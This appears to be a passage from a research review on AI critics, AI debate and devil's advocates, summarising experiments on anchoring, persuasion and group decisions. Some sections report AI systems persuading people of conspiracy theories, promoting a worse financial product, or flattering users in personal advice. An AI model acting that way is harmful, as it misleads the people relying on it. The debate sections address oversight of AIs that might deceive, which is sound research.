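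This is not a fair test of answers against considerations in general. The scenarios came from a well-known literature, so a language model could recognise them and give the textbook answer. Open questions such as "What does your own experience tell you about this?" are also much vaguer than an objection. An AI that said "You lose the $300 whichever room you use" would have told the user the fact that mattered and still left the choice to her.

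The subscription scenario shows how an objection can go wrong. In BIT's own testing without a decoy, the AI sometimes warned that the expensive subscription was a price anchor, which BIT considers a misuse of the concept. This may help explain why people who saw its advice were about 7 points more likely to choose the cheap option than people without AI. When there was a decoy, the AI correctly explained that the decoy pushed people towards the combined subscription, but then called that subscription the most logical choice, so its advice led people in the same direction as the decoy.

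The question-asking AI had one clear effect, on a moral problem with no accepted answer. Most people think it is morally acceptable to switch a runaway train onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five, but not to push a man off a bridge to stop the train. The AI's questions narrowed the difference in approval between the two actions by about 14 percentage points. BIT suggests the questions made people notice the similarity between the cases. That would make people more consistent, but it would improve their judgment only if the cases are morally alike. Many philosophers think using a man as an obstacle is morally different from redirecting a train.

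Uneven dropout is a serious weakness in all these results. Talking to the AI took time, and 94% of the people without AI finished the survey, compared with 70% of those whose AI gave answers and 65% of those whose AI asked questions. BIT calculated that some of the effects could shrink substantially or even reverse if the people who dropped out were those with the most extreme answers. When BIT took the AI away and presented new scenarios about a gym and a cinema ticket, the groups didn't differ significantly, so people don't seem to have learned to avoid the biases themselves.

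### Counterarguments as a teaching method

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested a chatbot that presented students with counterarguments and common misconceptions. They assigned 85 students and recent graduates to this chatbot, a standard one, one that asked them to explain what they had understood, or one that gave hints. Participants learned about an academic concept and solved a puzzle about finding coins with a balance scale. A researcher then graded their understanding.

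People with the counterargument chatbot scored higher than people with the standard one, by 0.32 standard deviations on the concept and 0.74 on the puzzle. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with about 21 people in each group, a true difference would have to be about one standard deviation for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result is compatible with no benefit and with a fairly large one. Hints helped most on the puzzle, with a significant gain of 1.14 standard deviations.

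The standard chatbot left its users overconfident. They rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3 on it, the lowest grade of any group. But this chatbot also gave longer answers than the others and had no buttons for quizzes or summaries, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the counterarguments.

Participants did not seem to resent being challenged. On the puzzle, Eleftheriou and colleagues found that the counterargument chatbot was the most mentally demanding of the four and the least frustrating. But people answered only about 0.8 of the roughly 2.5 challenges it posed per task. If they had been required to answer every challenge, they might have learned more, or they might have liked the chatbot less.

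Microsoft's experiment with 24 people drawing up shortlists adds little evidence on whether criticism improves decisions, because a shortlist has no right answer and the groups were even smaller. Drosos and colleagues did learn that whether people found the short critiques useful depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they already knew, whether they could act on the critique, and whether they felt responsible for the result. An evaluator who tests an AI critic on trivial tasks with paid strangers may therefore underestimate it.

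### Whether people take the disagreement seriously

An objection can't improve a person's judgement if the person dismisses the objection. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Atakan Atamer and colleagues at the University of Michigan. The researchers gave each of 482 American adults one of three personal dilemmas, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. Participants made a choice and rated how strongly they believed in it. They then read an AI response that either agreed with their reasoning or challenged it.

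People became more confident when the AI agreed with them, but not significantly less confident when it disagreed. When it disagreed, they thought less of the AI. They saw it as more machine-like and worse at understanding emotions, and were less interested in using it again for such conversations. If this pattern holds generally, even an AI that agreed and disagreed equally often would make its users more confident overall without giving them better reasons.

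The dilemmas had no right answer, so the experiment can't show that people were wrong to stand firm. A stranger's plan for someone else's marriage also deserves less weight than a fact about a bridge contract. But people can respond to an objection without changing sides. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a belief "switch", a change of position, from a belief "shift", a change in how convinced someone is. In the Michigan experiment, the challenge produced no significant shift either.

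*Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG, describes three experiments in which people tended to dismiss an AI's contradictory suggestions when events were going as they expected. They often assumed that the AI was malfunctioning. This would be a problem for an AI used to critique plans, because its objections are most useful while everything still seems to be going well.

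In other experiments, people did change their minds. Nautilus reports that more than 1,000 people discussed a conspiracy theory of their choice with GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief in it fell by an average of 20%. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that such conversations also reduced belief when participants thought the AI was a human. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* extended the method to 1,224 people whose beliefs were tied to deep religious and ethnic identities.

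These experiments differ from the Michigan one in ways that favour the AI. The beliefs concerned facts, the AI could cite evidence against them, and participants could reply. Nearly all the beliefs were also false, so the AI had few chances to talk people out of correct ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about how an equally persuasive AI would affect people who were right, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that AI can also persuade people to adopt false beliefs.

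### Why people argue less with an AI

Experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) suggest that people can be too receptive to an AI. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were more persuaded.

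According to Tomaino, people see little point in arguing with an AI because they think its position is fixed. Arguing usually makes people come up with reasons for their own view, which makes them harder to persuade. The AI's advantage in persuasion shrank when the researchers told participants that it could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants received a single message that they couldn't reply to.

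This may help explain why the Michigan participants were unmoved, since they too seem to have received just one response. But Tomaino compared the same arguments labeled as coming from an AI or a human, while the Michigan researchers compared an AI that disagreed with one that agreed. So an AI's objections could have little effect on people and still have more effect than the same objections from a human.

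Users who don't argue with an AI critic are more likely to accept its objections, which raises the correction rate when the objections are valid and the spoiling rate when they are wrong. These users also miss the benefit Mill described. Designers who want users to test objections could tell them that the critic will withdraw an objection if given a good reason, but the critic would have to actually do so, and fewer users would be persuaded.

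### Outside the laboratory

Participants in an experiment read the AI's objections because they were asked to, but other users can close the window or choose a more agreeable chatbot. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* describes a March 2026 study in *Science* that found chatbots giving advice on personal conflicts affirmed the user more often than a human would. Users trusted these affirming responses more and were more likely to return for more advice.

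Experimental results may also fail to carry over outside the experiment. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute study of nearly 20,000 conversations, in which AIs moved people's views on policy about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Yet Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside such studies. Persuading voters is a different task from criticising a plan on request, and people who ask for criticism have more reason to pay attention to it. Researchers could find out how much attention they pay by giving forecasters an AI critic for several months, letting them switch it off whenever they liked, and comparing their scores with those of forecasters who were never offered one. The comparison would have to include everyone who was offered the critic, even those who stopped using it after a week.

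## Do AI debates and AI devil's advocates in groups help?

When one AI disagrees with one person, the person has to judge its objections alone. A second AI could help by arguing the other side. Suppose one AI argues that the bridge will open late and another that it will open on time. If the first claims that the contract lets the builder finish ninety days late, the second can reply that the contract contains no such clause. The forecaster can then compare how well each side answers the other instead of checking every claim herself.

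A drawback of AI debate is that one of the two AIs is always defending a false answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed AI debate in 2018, hypothesized that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. They wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, so researchers usually score a debate by whether the judge picks the right answer, not by whether the judge understands the question better. Debate also starts from two fixed answers, so neither AI has a reason to suggest a third answer or a different framing, as a good critic might.

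### How debate and consultancy work

Maria Victoria Carro and her colleagues ran the latest experiments with human judges, described in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). Each judge read two statements about a scientific or technological development, chose the one that seemed true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement. In each of three rounds, both AIs wrote up to 100 words at the same time, so each could answer only what the other had written in earlier rounds. Finally, the judge chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

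Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer. The judge can ask questions between the consultant's statements. The assigned answer is false about half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States constrained an existing market by banning such flights. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable. The AI defending the true statement pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, so its opponent had to insist that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. A judge who had heard of Concorde could immediately tell which AI was right. This illustrates how refuting a lie is supposed to be easier than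 telling one. But the researchers had required each AI to stick to a general position on the topic, in this case that supersonic aircraft did or didn't exist, which may have made some false statements unusually hard to defend.

### Fewer right answers lost

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, completed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The AIs ran on GPT-4o and could cite reference sources, and judges could question both the debaters and the consultant.

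The published figures from the two experiments give the following correction and spoiling rates.

| Claims and format | Right before | Right after | Correction rate | Spoiling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| Technology, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41% | 44% |
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 46% | 31% |

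In both experiments, consultants corrected wrong answers at least as often as debates did. Debate did better overall because it changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. A consultant arguing for a falsehood faces only the judge's questions, but a debater doing the same also faces an opponent who argues back.

The experiment on technology provides limited evidence. Of the 507 people in Carro and colleagues' five experiments, only 92 were in this debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The debate group also began with more wrong answers, so it had more room to improve, and chance could explain the gap between the two groups' final scores. When judges in another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, 58.4% were right, which was not significantly better than guessing.

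In the larger COVID-19 experiment, final accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with debate, a significant difference. In the version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Rahman and colleagues report an advantage of 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

Debate also did less to inflate confidence. In Carro and colleagues' study, the consultancy judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while their accuracy slipped. On the COVID-19 claims, judges had an average Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who answered 50% to every claim would have scored 0.25, which is better than the consultancy average.

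Prior beliefs affected the results, but not in a simple way. On the technology claims, people who began with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft, improved from 20% to 44% after a debate, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. On the COVID-19 claims, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was only 4.7 points, which could be chance. Sceptics were also more likely to keep a right answer when a consultant argued against it (61%, compared with 40% of people with mainstream views), perhaps because people who distrust official accounts also distrust an AI's account.

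### One critic or two advocates?

The table shows how many judges in Rahman and colleagues' study ended up right when the consultant agreed or disagreed with their first answer.

| | Judge right at first | Judge wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argues for the true answer | 90% | 75% |
| Consultant argues for the false answer | 49% | 19% |

A consultant that argues against the judge's first answer is in effect an AI critic. Its objections corrected 75% of the judges' wrong answers but also led them to abandon 51% of their right ones. At those rates, a critic that always opposes the user raises accuracy only among people who are right less than 60% of the time. For debate, the threshold is 75%. The judges in this experiment were right a little over 60% of the time at first, so debate made them more accurate, while opposition from one AI made them slightly less accurate.

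This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between one critic and two opposed advocates, and the two advocates did better. But the consultant had to defend its assigned answer to the end. A critic that withdrew bad objections after a good reply might turn fewer right answers into wrong ones.

### When the AI is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could discuss the questions with an older OpenAI model and knew that it was usually but not always right. Half the participants first read an argument by the model for each of the two answers.

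Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. People who read them finished with 73% right, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the AI alone. The arguments did make people less inclined to move towards the AI's answer. In an unplanned comparison, those who had read both arguments were more accurate on questions where the AI was wrong. But because the AI was usually right, doubting it also worsened their Brier scores.

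Much of the apparent conflict with the debate experiments comes from what the researchers compared debate with. A consultant that is wrong half the time is easy to beat, since a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Someone who always believed the AI in Recchia and colleagues' experiment would have scored 75%. The COVID-19 results show how much this matters. Judges there ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If a consultant were right with probability *a* and people reacted to it in the same way, their accuracy would be

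0.84*a* + 0.37(1 − *a*)

This reaches the 70% that people achieved with debate when *a* is about 0.70. With an AI that was right 75% of the time, consultancy would have done slightly better than debate. People would probably react differently to an AI they knew to be reliable, so the exact figure means little. But debate's advantage clearly shrinks as the AI that would otherwise give the answer gets more accurate, at least when that AI is trying to be right. Irving and his colleagues were concerned with a different problem, an AI that might be trying to deceive its user.

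The experiments also differed in what the judges read. Recchia and colleagues' participants saw one argument for each answer, with no rebuttals, which are important if debate works by exposing false claims. The model also wrote its arguments without sources, whereas the COVID-19 debaters had references to cite. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. In earlier work they review, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When AI judges had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than asking the judge directly.

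In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried supplying considerations instead of arguments. They showed 106 freelancers an AI's answers to 48 questions, again right 75% of the time, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes checking each answer online. Half the freelancers also received an AI-written list of things to look up, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban verb. For each question the AI got wrong, experts judged that at least one item on the list would point a non-expert in a helpful direction, though often fewer than half of the items would. The lists did not help, as freelancers who had them got 73% of the questions right and the others got 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

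### AI judges are poor stand-ins for people

AI judges are much cheaper than human ones, but the results suggest that relying on them to test debates could badly mislead developers, who might reject a format that helps people or overestimate one that doesn't. Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false general belief and then showed it debates. Its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, whereas people with false beliefs had improved. Models without an assigned belief varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges human-like personas, and these judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

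### Devil's advocates and group decisions

In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges read a debate and then discussed it with one another. The discussion barely changed their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Unlike the students who chose a pilot in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment, these judges had all read the same material, so the discussion could not bring out facts that only some of them knew.

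An AI could also join the discussion. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried this early on with GPT-3.5 in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Their 350 participants worked in 120 groups of two or three to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw one from a separate AI called RiskComp, discussed the case by chat and then predicted again. The majority's view became the group's decision.

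The researchers tested four devil's advocates, two that opposed RiskComp's prediction and two that opposed the majority's first opinion. In each pair, one posted three short critiques at the start and posted nothing after that. The other replied whenever someone argued for the view it opposed.

Only the interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The *p*-value was .047, and if none of the four advocates had any effect, at least one of the comparisons would still look that strong in roughly one experiment in six. The result is interesting mainly because this advocate argued for the wrong prediction more often than not. It always opposed RiskComp, which was right on about 56% of the cases in the pool. Groups with this advocate still did no worse than groups without one, and they wrote about 200 more words. That fits the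 idea that a wrong objection can help by making a discussion fuller, but the experiment can't show that the longer discussions caused the better decisions.

The advocates that opposed the majority had no clear effect on accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suspect the advocates' arguments were not convincing enough. Some groups lost patience when an advocate repeated itself or kept raising facts that weren't in the defendant's file, and one participant suggested they "let the devil dance by its own".

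Two larger experiments used hidden profiles, where members do have unshared facts to pool. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports on 1,475 people in 281 groups who had to choose a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator got them to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least active members. But neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice. Sharing more facts may not be enough if members still don't share the ones that would change the decision.

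*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) found that an AI facilitator improved decisions in an experiment with 138 groups of three. With the AI, 56.5% of groups agreed on the best job candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The AI messaged either the whole group or each member privately. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate. Every group with the AI got all three, so the objections may account for most of the improvement or none of it. Testing this would require groups whose AI summarised and encouraged but never objected.

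### Speaking for the junior member

AI devil's advocates, like human ones, can improve a group's decisions without improving its members' experience. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, people with the most helpful devil's advocate rated their own performance lower than any other group did. They also found their teammates' information less precise and less useful than people without an advocate did. The constant argument may have made them see both themselves and their teammates as less competent.

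*Voice for the Voiceless* reports nearly the opposite result. Its AI made some people happier without visibly changing what the group decided. The researchers put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Everyone believed the seniors could influence the junior's pay. Each group chose whom to promote and which company to sign a contract with. The instructions led seniors to prefer safe options and juniors to prefer ambitious ones.

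Every group did one task without AI. For the other task, half the groups had an AI that posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. The researchers expected the second design to protect juniors who were afraid to disagree openly.

| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI makes its own counterarguments | AI passes on the junior's views |
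|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt they had influence | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the decision | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI made its own counterarguments, and some said it was a relief not to be the only one disagreeing. When the AI passed on their views instead, they felt less safe and less influential than with no AI. They had hoped the group would take their opinions more seriously, but saw the seniors ignore them. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Presenting the junior's view as the AI's also hid that a colleague sincerely held it.

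The groups chose the safe option that seniors preferred in about 80% of decisions. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether that was a mistake, or whether the juniors' greater satisfaction came with better reasoning. Only 12 juniors used each kind of AI. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) also found that counterarguments made people more satisfied, especially juniors, without significantly increasing their workload. But its 12 groups did the same tasks under the same rules and may be the same groups, so this is probably not an independent replication.

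### A challenger for managers

In *Beyond the Recommender*, an early-stage information-systems paper, Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026) contrast two designs for business software. A "Recommender-AI" tells a manager what to do, while a "Challenger-AI" questions the manager's assumptions and points out weaknesses. They expect the challenger to improve decisions by making managers work through more information, but also to require more mental effort. They propose to compare the two designs on the quality of managers' decisions and on managers' confidence.

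As with consultancy, the result of such a comparison will depend heavily on how often the recommendations are right. Researchers could find out when a manager is better off with a challenger by varying the recommender's accuracy and including managers with no AI.

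## When do AI considerations anchor people instead of widening their thinking?

An AI that challenges a manager's assumptions also directs her attention to the ones it mentions. People can anchor on the first idea or framing they meet, as well as on the first number. The AI can pull her estimate towards a figure it suggests. It can also determine which issues seem relevant. If it starts with the steel supplier, for example, she may think about suppliers and forget the weather. And if it lists five risks, she may not look for others herself.

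Researchers know most about how anchoring shifts people's estimates. Their experiments with AI have mostly used systems that gave answers or argued for one side, so the results apply only partly to an AI that raises considerations.

### How an anchor works

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than a number that seemed to come from a wheel of fortune. They then asked for their best estimate. People who saw 65% guessed 45% on average, and people who saw 10% guessed 25%.

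Experience offers little protection against anchoring. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment with trial judges who had worked for more than 15 years on average. A computer science student in the role of prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months in prison for the same crime, and judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer. In other experiments, neither a prize for accuracy nor a warning about the bias reduced anchoring, and one experiment still found the effect a week later.

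Mussweiler and Strack explain anchoring by which facts come to mind. Someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks first considers whether it might cost exactly that, and thinks of Mercedes and BMW. Expensive cars are then easier to remember when she makes her own estimate. If this is right, an AI critic could anchor people without mentioning any number, since a consideration also brings related facts to mind.

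The explanation also suggests that anchoring can be reduced by making people think of facts that conflict with the anchor. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this on 60 car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter showed each of them a ten-year-old Opel and said he thought it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. Half the experts then valued the car. The others were first told that a friend thought the figure was too low (or too high) and had to give arguments against the figure.

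The table shows how much of the gap between the two anchors reappeared in people's judgements.

| Judgement | Anchors | Gap between average judgements | Share of the anchor gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries in the UN | 10% and 65% | 20 points | 36% |
| Prison sentence | 12 and 34 months | almost 8 months | about 35% |
| Car, no reasons requested | 2,800 and 5,000 marks | 1,043 marks | 47% |
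| Car, reasons against the figure | 2,800 and 5,000 marks | 347 marks | 16% |

A vague objection and a request for reasons therefore removed about two-thirds of the effect, which is encouraging for using AI as a critic. But part of the improvement may have come from the friend's opinion, because the friend told the experts whether the figure was too high or too low, and the other group never heard this.

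In a second, less reassuring experiment, 31 students estimated the probability of political events, such as Chancellor Helmut Kohl winning the next election, after seeing an anchor of 20% or 80%. Before estimating, some listed three reasons why the event would happen, and others listed three reasons why it wouldn't. The direction of the reasons moved the estimates by 0.97 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for the anchors, but listing reasons did not significantly shrink the gap between estimates made after high and low anchors. Reasons can therefore pull a judgement just as a number can. An AI that only asks why the bridge might be late will tend to lower forecasts that were already too low as well as those that were too high. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgement, which would raise the spoiling rate.

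### When an AI argues for one side

The experiment closest to a sales conversation comes from the University of Bayreuth. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two providers of the same virtual index fund. One charged a lower commission on each payment and the other a lower management fee at the end. For someone who pays in *x* each period, with commission *β* and management fee *α*, the final value is proportional to

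(*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*)

Since the market affects both funds equally, one provider is always better for a given contribution *x*, but it is hard to see which. Suppose provider A charges a commission of 1 and a fee of 10%, while B charges 5 and 5%. Someone who pays in 50 does better with A (44.1 against 42.75), and someone who pays in 100 does better with B (90.25 against 89.1).

A chatbot promoting the better provider raised the share of people who chose that provider by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, the share who chose the better one fell by 29.3 points. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice did not weaken its influence. Human amateurs who could earn a commission were significantly less persuasive than the chatbot. People who said they worked as financial advisers were more persuasive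 than the amateurs but still less persuasive than the chatbot.

The chatbot argued one-sidedly for an answer, but the experiment also shows how true considerations can mislead. One salesman can honestly praise A's low commission while another honestly praises B's low fee, and the investor needs both facts and some way to combine them. An AI critic that only raises objections is also one-sided, even when every objection is true. It probably sways people less than the chatbot did because it doesn't recommend a particular choice, but the experiment can't show how much less.

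Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested plain answers from an AI. Across five experiments, 3,132 people faced six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so that trusting it could not be a sensible way to save effort.

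In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. Across the groups with no money at stake, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers that they had or could have reached. Only one experiment measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it.

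These results are weak evidence of how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the AI was wrong by design. They also don't apply directly to considerations, since an objection gives the user no answer to copy. But a fluent list of considerations might make someone feel ready to decide too soon. An experiment on AI critics could detect this if it let participants answer "I don't know", an option that most of the experiments discussed so far did not offer.

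*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* examines something closer to offering considerations, because the AI gave reasons and evidence in a conversation. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief by 13.7 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard version had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

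Participants said they learned more new information from the AI that promoted the theory, and they rated its arguments as stronger. People can therefore feel that an AI has widened their thinking when it has misled them. A second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims, brought belief in the theory below its starting level. This is some evidence that contrary considerations can undo the effect of one-sided ones. But participants also learned then that the first AI had deceived them, which may have been enough to lower their belief. Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

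The wording of an argument, as well as its content, can affect how well people judge it. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, had language models add emotion to fallacious arguments while keeping the faulty logic. For example, a model took the argument that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them, and added an invitation to imagine the joy of watching them dart around the room. With such additions, people's accuracy at telling whether an argument was fallacious fell by 5.5% in relative terms. A reader who was right 80% of the time would then be right about 76% of the time. Their score for naming the type of fallacy fell by 14.5%.

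The experiment tested fallacious arguments rather than objections to a reader's own plan, but objections are arguments too, so the finding may carry over fairly well. An AI critic that writes vividly could make its wrong objections harder to detect. Some of the drop may have another cause, because in an earlier check the models kept the original fallacy in only 89% of their rewrites, though Chen and colleagues then used the better models for the main experiment.

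### Different people, similar ideas

An AI can widen each person's thinking and still narrow a group's. Suppose ten planners each have an independent 20% chance of thinking of a certain risk. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Now suppose they all read the same AI-written list, which has a 50% chance of including the risk, and don't search for themselves. Each planner is now more likely to know about the risk, but the chance that anybody knows about it has fallen to 50%. If they search on their own before reading the list, that chance rises to 95%.

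Sarkar (2025) calls the tendency of AI users to produce similar work "mechanised convergence" and cites a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues as typical evidence for it. In *AI's growing threat to challenging ideas*, the philosopher Armin Schulz argues on theoretical grounds that language models reproduce the average of what people write and therefore favour conventional ideas. Training and instructions can push a model away from the average, so his argument is weaker for a system set up to object. The Chinese panel even rated an AI as more original than philosophers, though users' work could still converge if they all received the same original answer.

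In the Bayreuth experiment, Greubel and colleagues found that the chatbot's advice varied less from one conversation to the next than human advice did. The assistant that Schoenegger and colleagues told to reason badly may also have pushed its users' forecasts in the same direction. Neither experiment counted how many different considerations people came up with, which the planners' example requires. An evaluator could pool the lists of people who used an AI, separately pool those of an equally large group who didn't, and count the distinct valid points in each pool.

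### Exploring for oneself

Some philosophers would object to letting an AI search for considerations even if its list were complete. P.D. Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, argues in *Offloading to AI Means Not Doing Philosophy* (2026) that writing is a way of exploring ideas. Magnus often starts a paper with a conclusion in mind and stops believing it after spelling out the argument. Someone who lets a language model fill in the details misses this chance to change their mind.

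Magnus makes a similar case for reading Descartes' *Meditations* instead of a summary. A teacher's list of insights can't replace the book, because Magnus notices something different on each reading and expects students to find things the teacher missed. A list of considerations is limited in the same way, since it contains only what its author thought worth listing. The reader can't see what the author left out between the items or which lines of thought the author didn't pursue. RAND's *In Defense of Drudgery* (2025) makes a more practical version of the point, that people who search the literature by hand come across things they weren't looking for.

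One reply to Magnus is that a person can explore ideas with an AI. *Explosion Drawings*, in Good Internet, describes using a language model as an "external sandbox" for trying out ideas, and reports that one piece of generated text led its writer to old notes and a new comparison. Magnus objects to handing over the writing or the reading. An AI that critiques a finished draft leaves both to the author, and may prompt the kind of change of mind that Magnus values.

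If an AI raises one objection and the author has to work out where it leads, she still does most of the exploring, but if it supplies ten objections with a reply to each, she is just reading a summary. People don't search neutrally on their own either, since they usually begin with what they already know. When the aim is a good decision rather than understanding, having fewer options can help. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions (2026)* reports that people made better decisions when an AI limited their options.

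### Judging before consulting the AI

One possible remedy is to form a view before consulting the AI. *Judge first, then ask*, a training module, describes an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which 150 people made judgements either before or after seeing a simulated AI's advice. Those who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong, but those who saw the advice first did better when the AI was right.

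The trade-off arises because a person's own first answer is also an anchor. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on topics such as skin cancer and fake videos. When an AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong.

Berger and colleagues compared this ordinary use of advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI each answer alone and, if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Its accuracy was 10.4 points higher than that of ordinary advice when the AI was right, and 11.9 points lower when the AI was wrong. If those two figures held elsewhere, the procedure would be better whenever the AI was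 right more than about 53% of the time. In these datasets the AI was right 77% of the time. The procedure needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

The second person did not reliably catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, presumably because the same cases were hard for everyone. People and AIs can therefore make the same errors even when neither has influenced the other.

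All of this concerns answers, and a tie-breaker can't vote between two lists of considerations. But people can write down their own view and reasons before reading the AI's, which preserves whatever they would have found alone. It's harder to keep the AI independent of the person, because the AI has to see a plan before it can object. Reicherts and Zhang (2025) found signs of this problem in a study of investment decisions. An AI that built on people's own reasoning fitted their thinking better, but one that simply made recommendations gave them more new insights. A user who wants both could first ask for considerations without revealing her position, then ask for objections to her plan.

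### Friction and adaptive support

Another approach is to make it less convenient to agree with an AI. Monideepa Tarafdar and her colleagues call one version "generating friction". In *Want AI to make your workforce smarter?* (Dunham, 2026), Tarafdar gives the example of a professor who describes a planned course, explains why it should succeed, and then asks the AI for five reasons it might fail. A study of 45 knowledge workers found that using AI to challenge one's own ideas can significantly improve performance. This is only modest evidence that friction causes the improvement, because people who seek out criticism may be more careful workers to begin with.

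Giving people a reason to be careful also helps somewhat. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for each right answer and charged 10 cents for each wrong one, people consulted the AI less often and their accuracy with it rose from 10% to 17%. Unpaid people without AI still did better, at 28%. In a later experiment with reminders of the stakes, people who could consult the AI declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those who couldn't.

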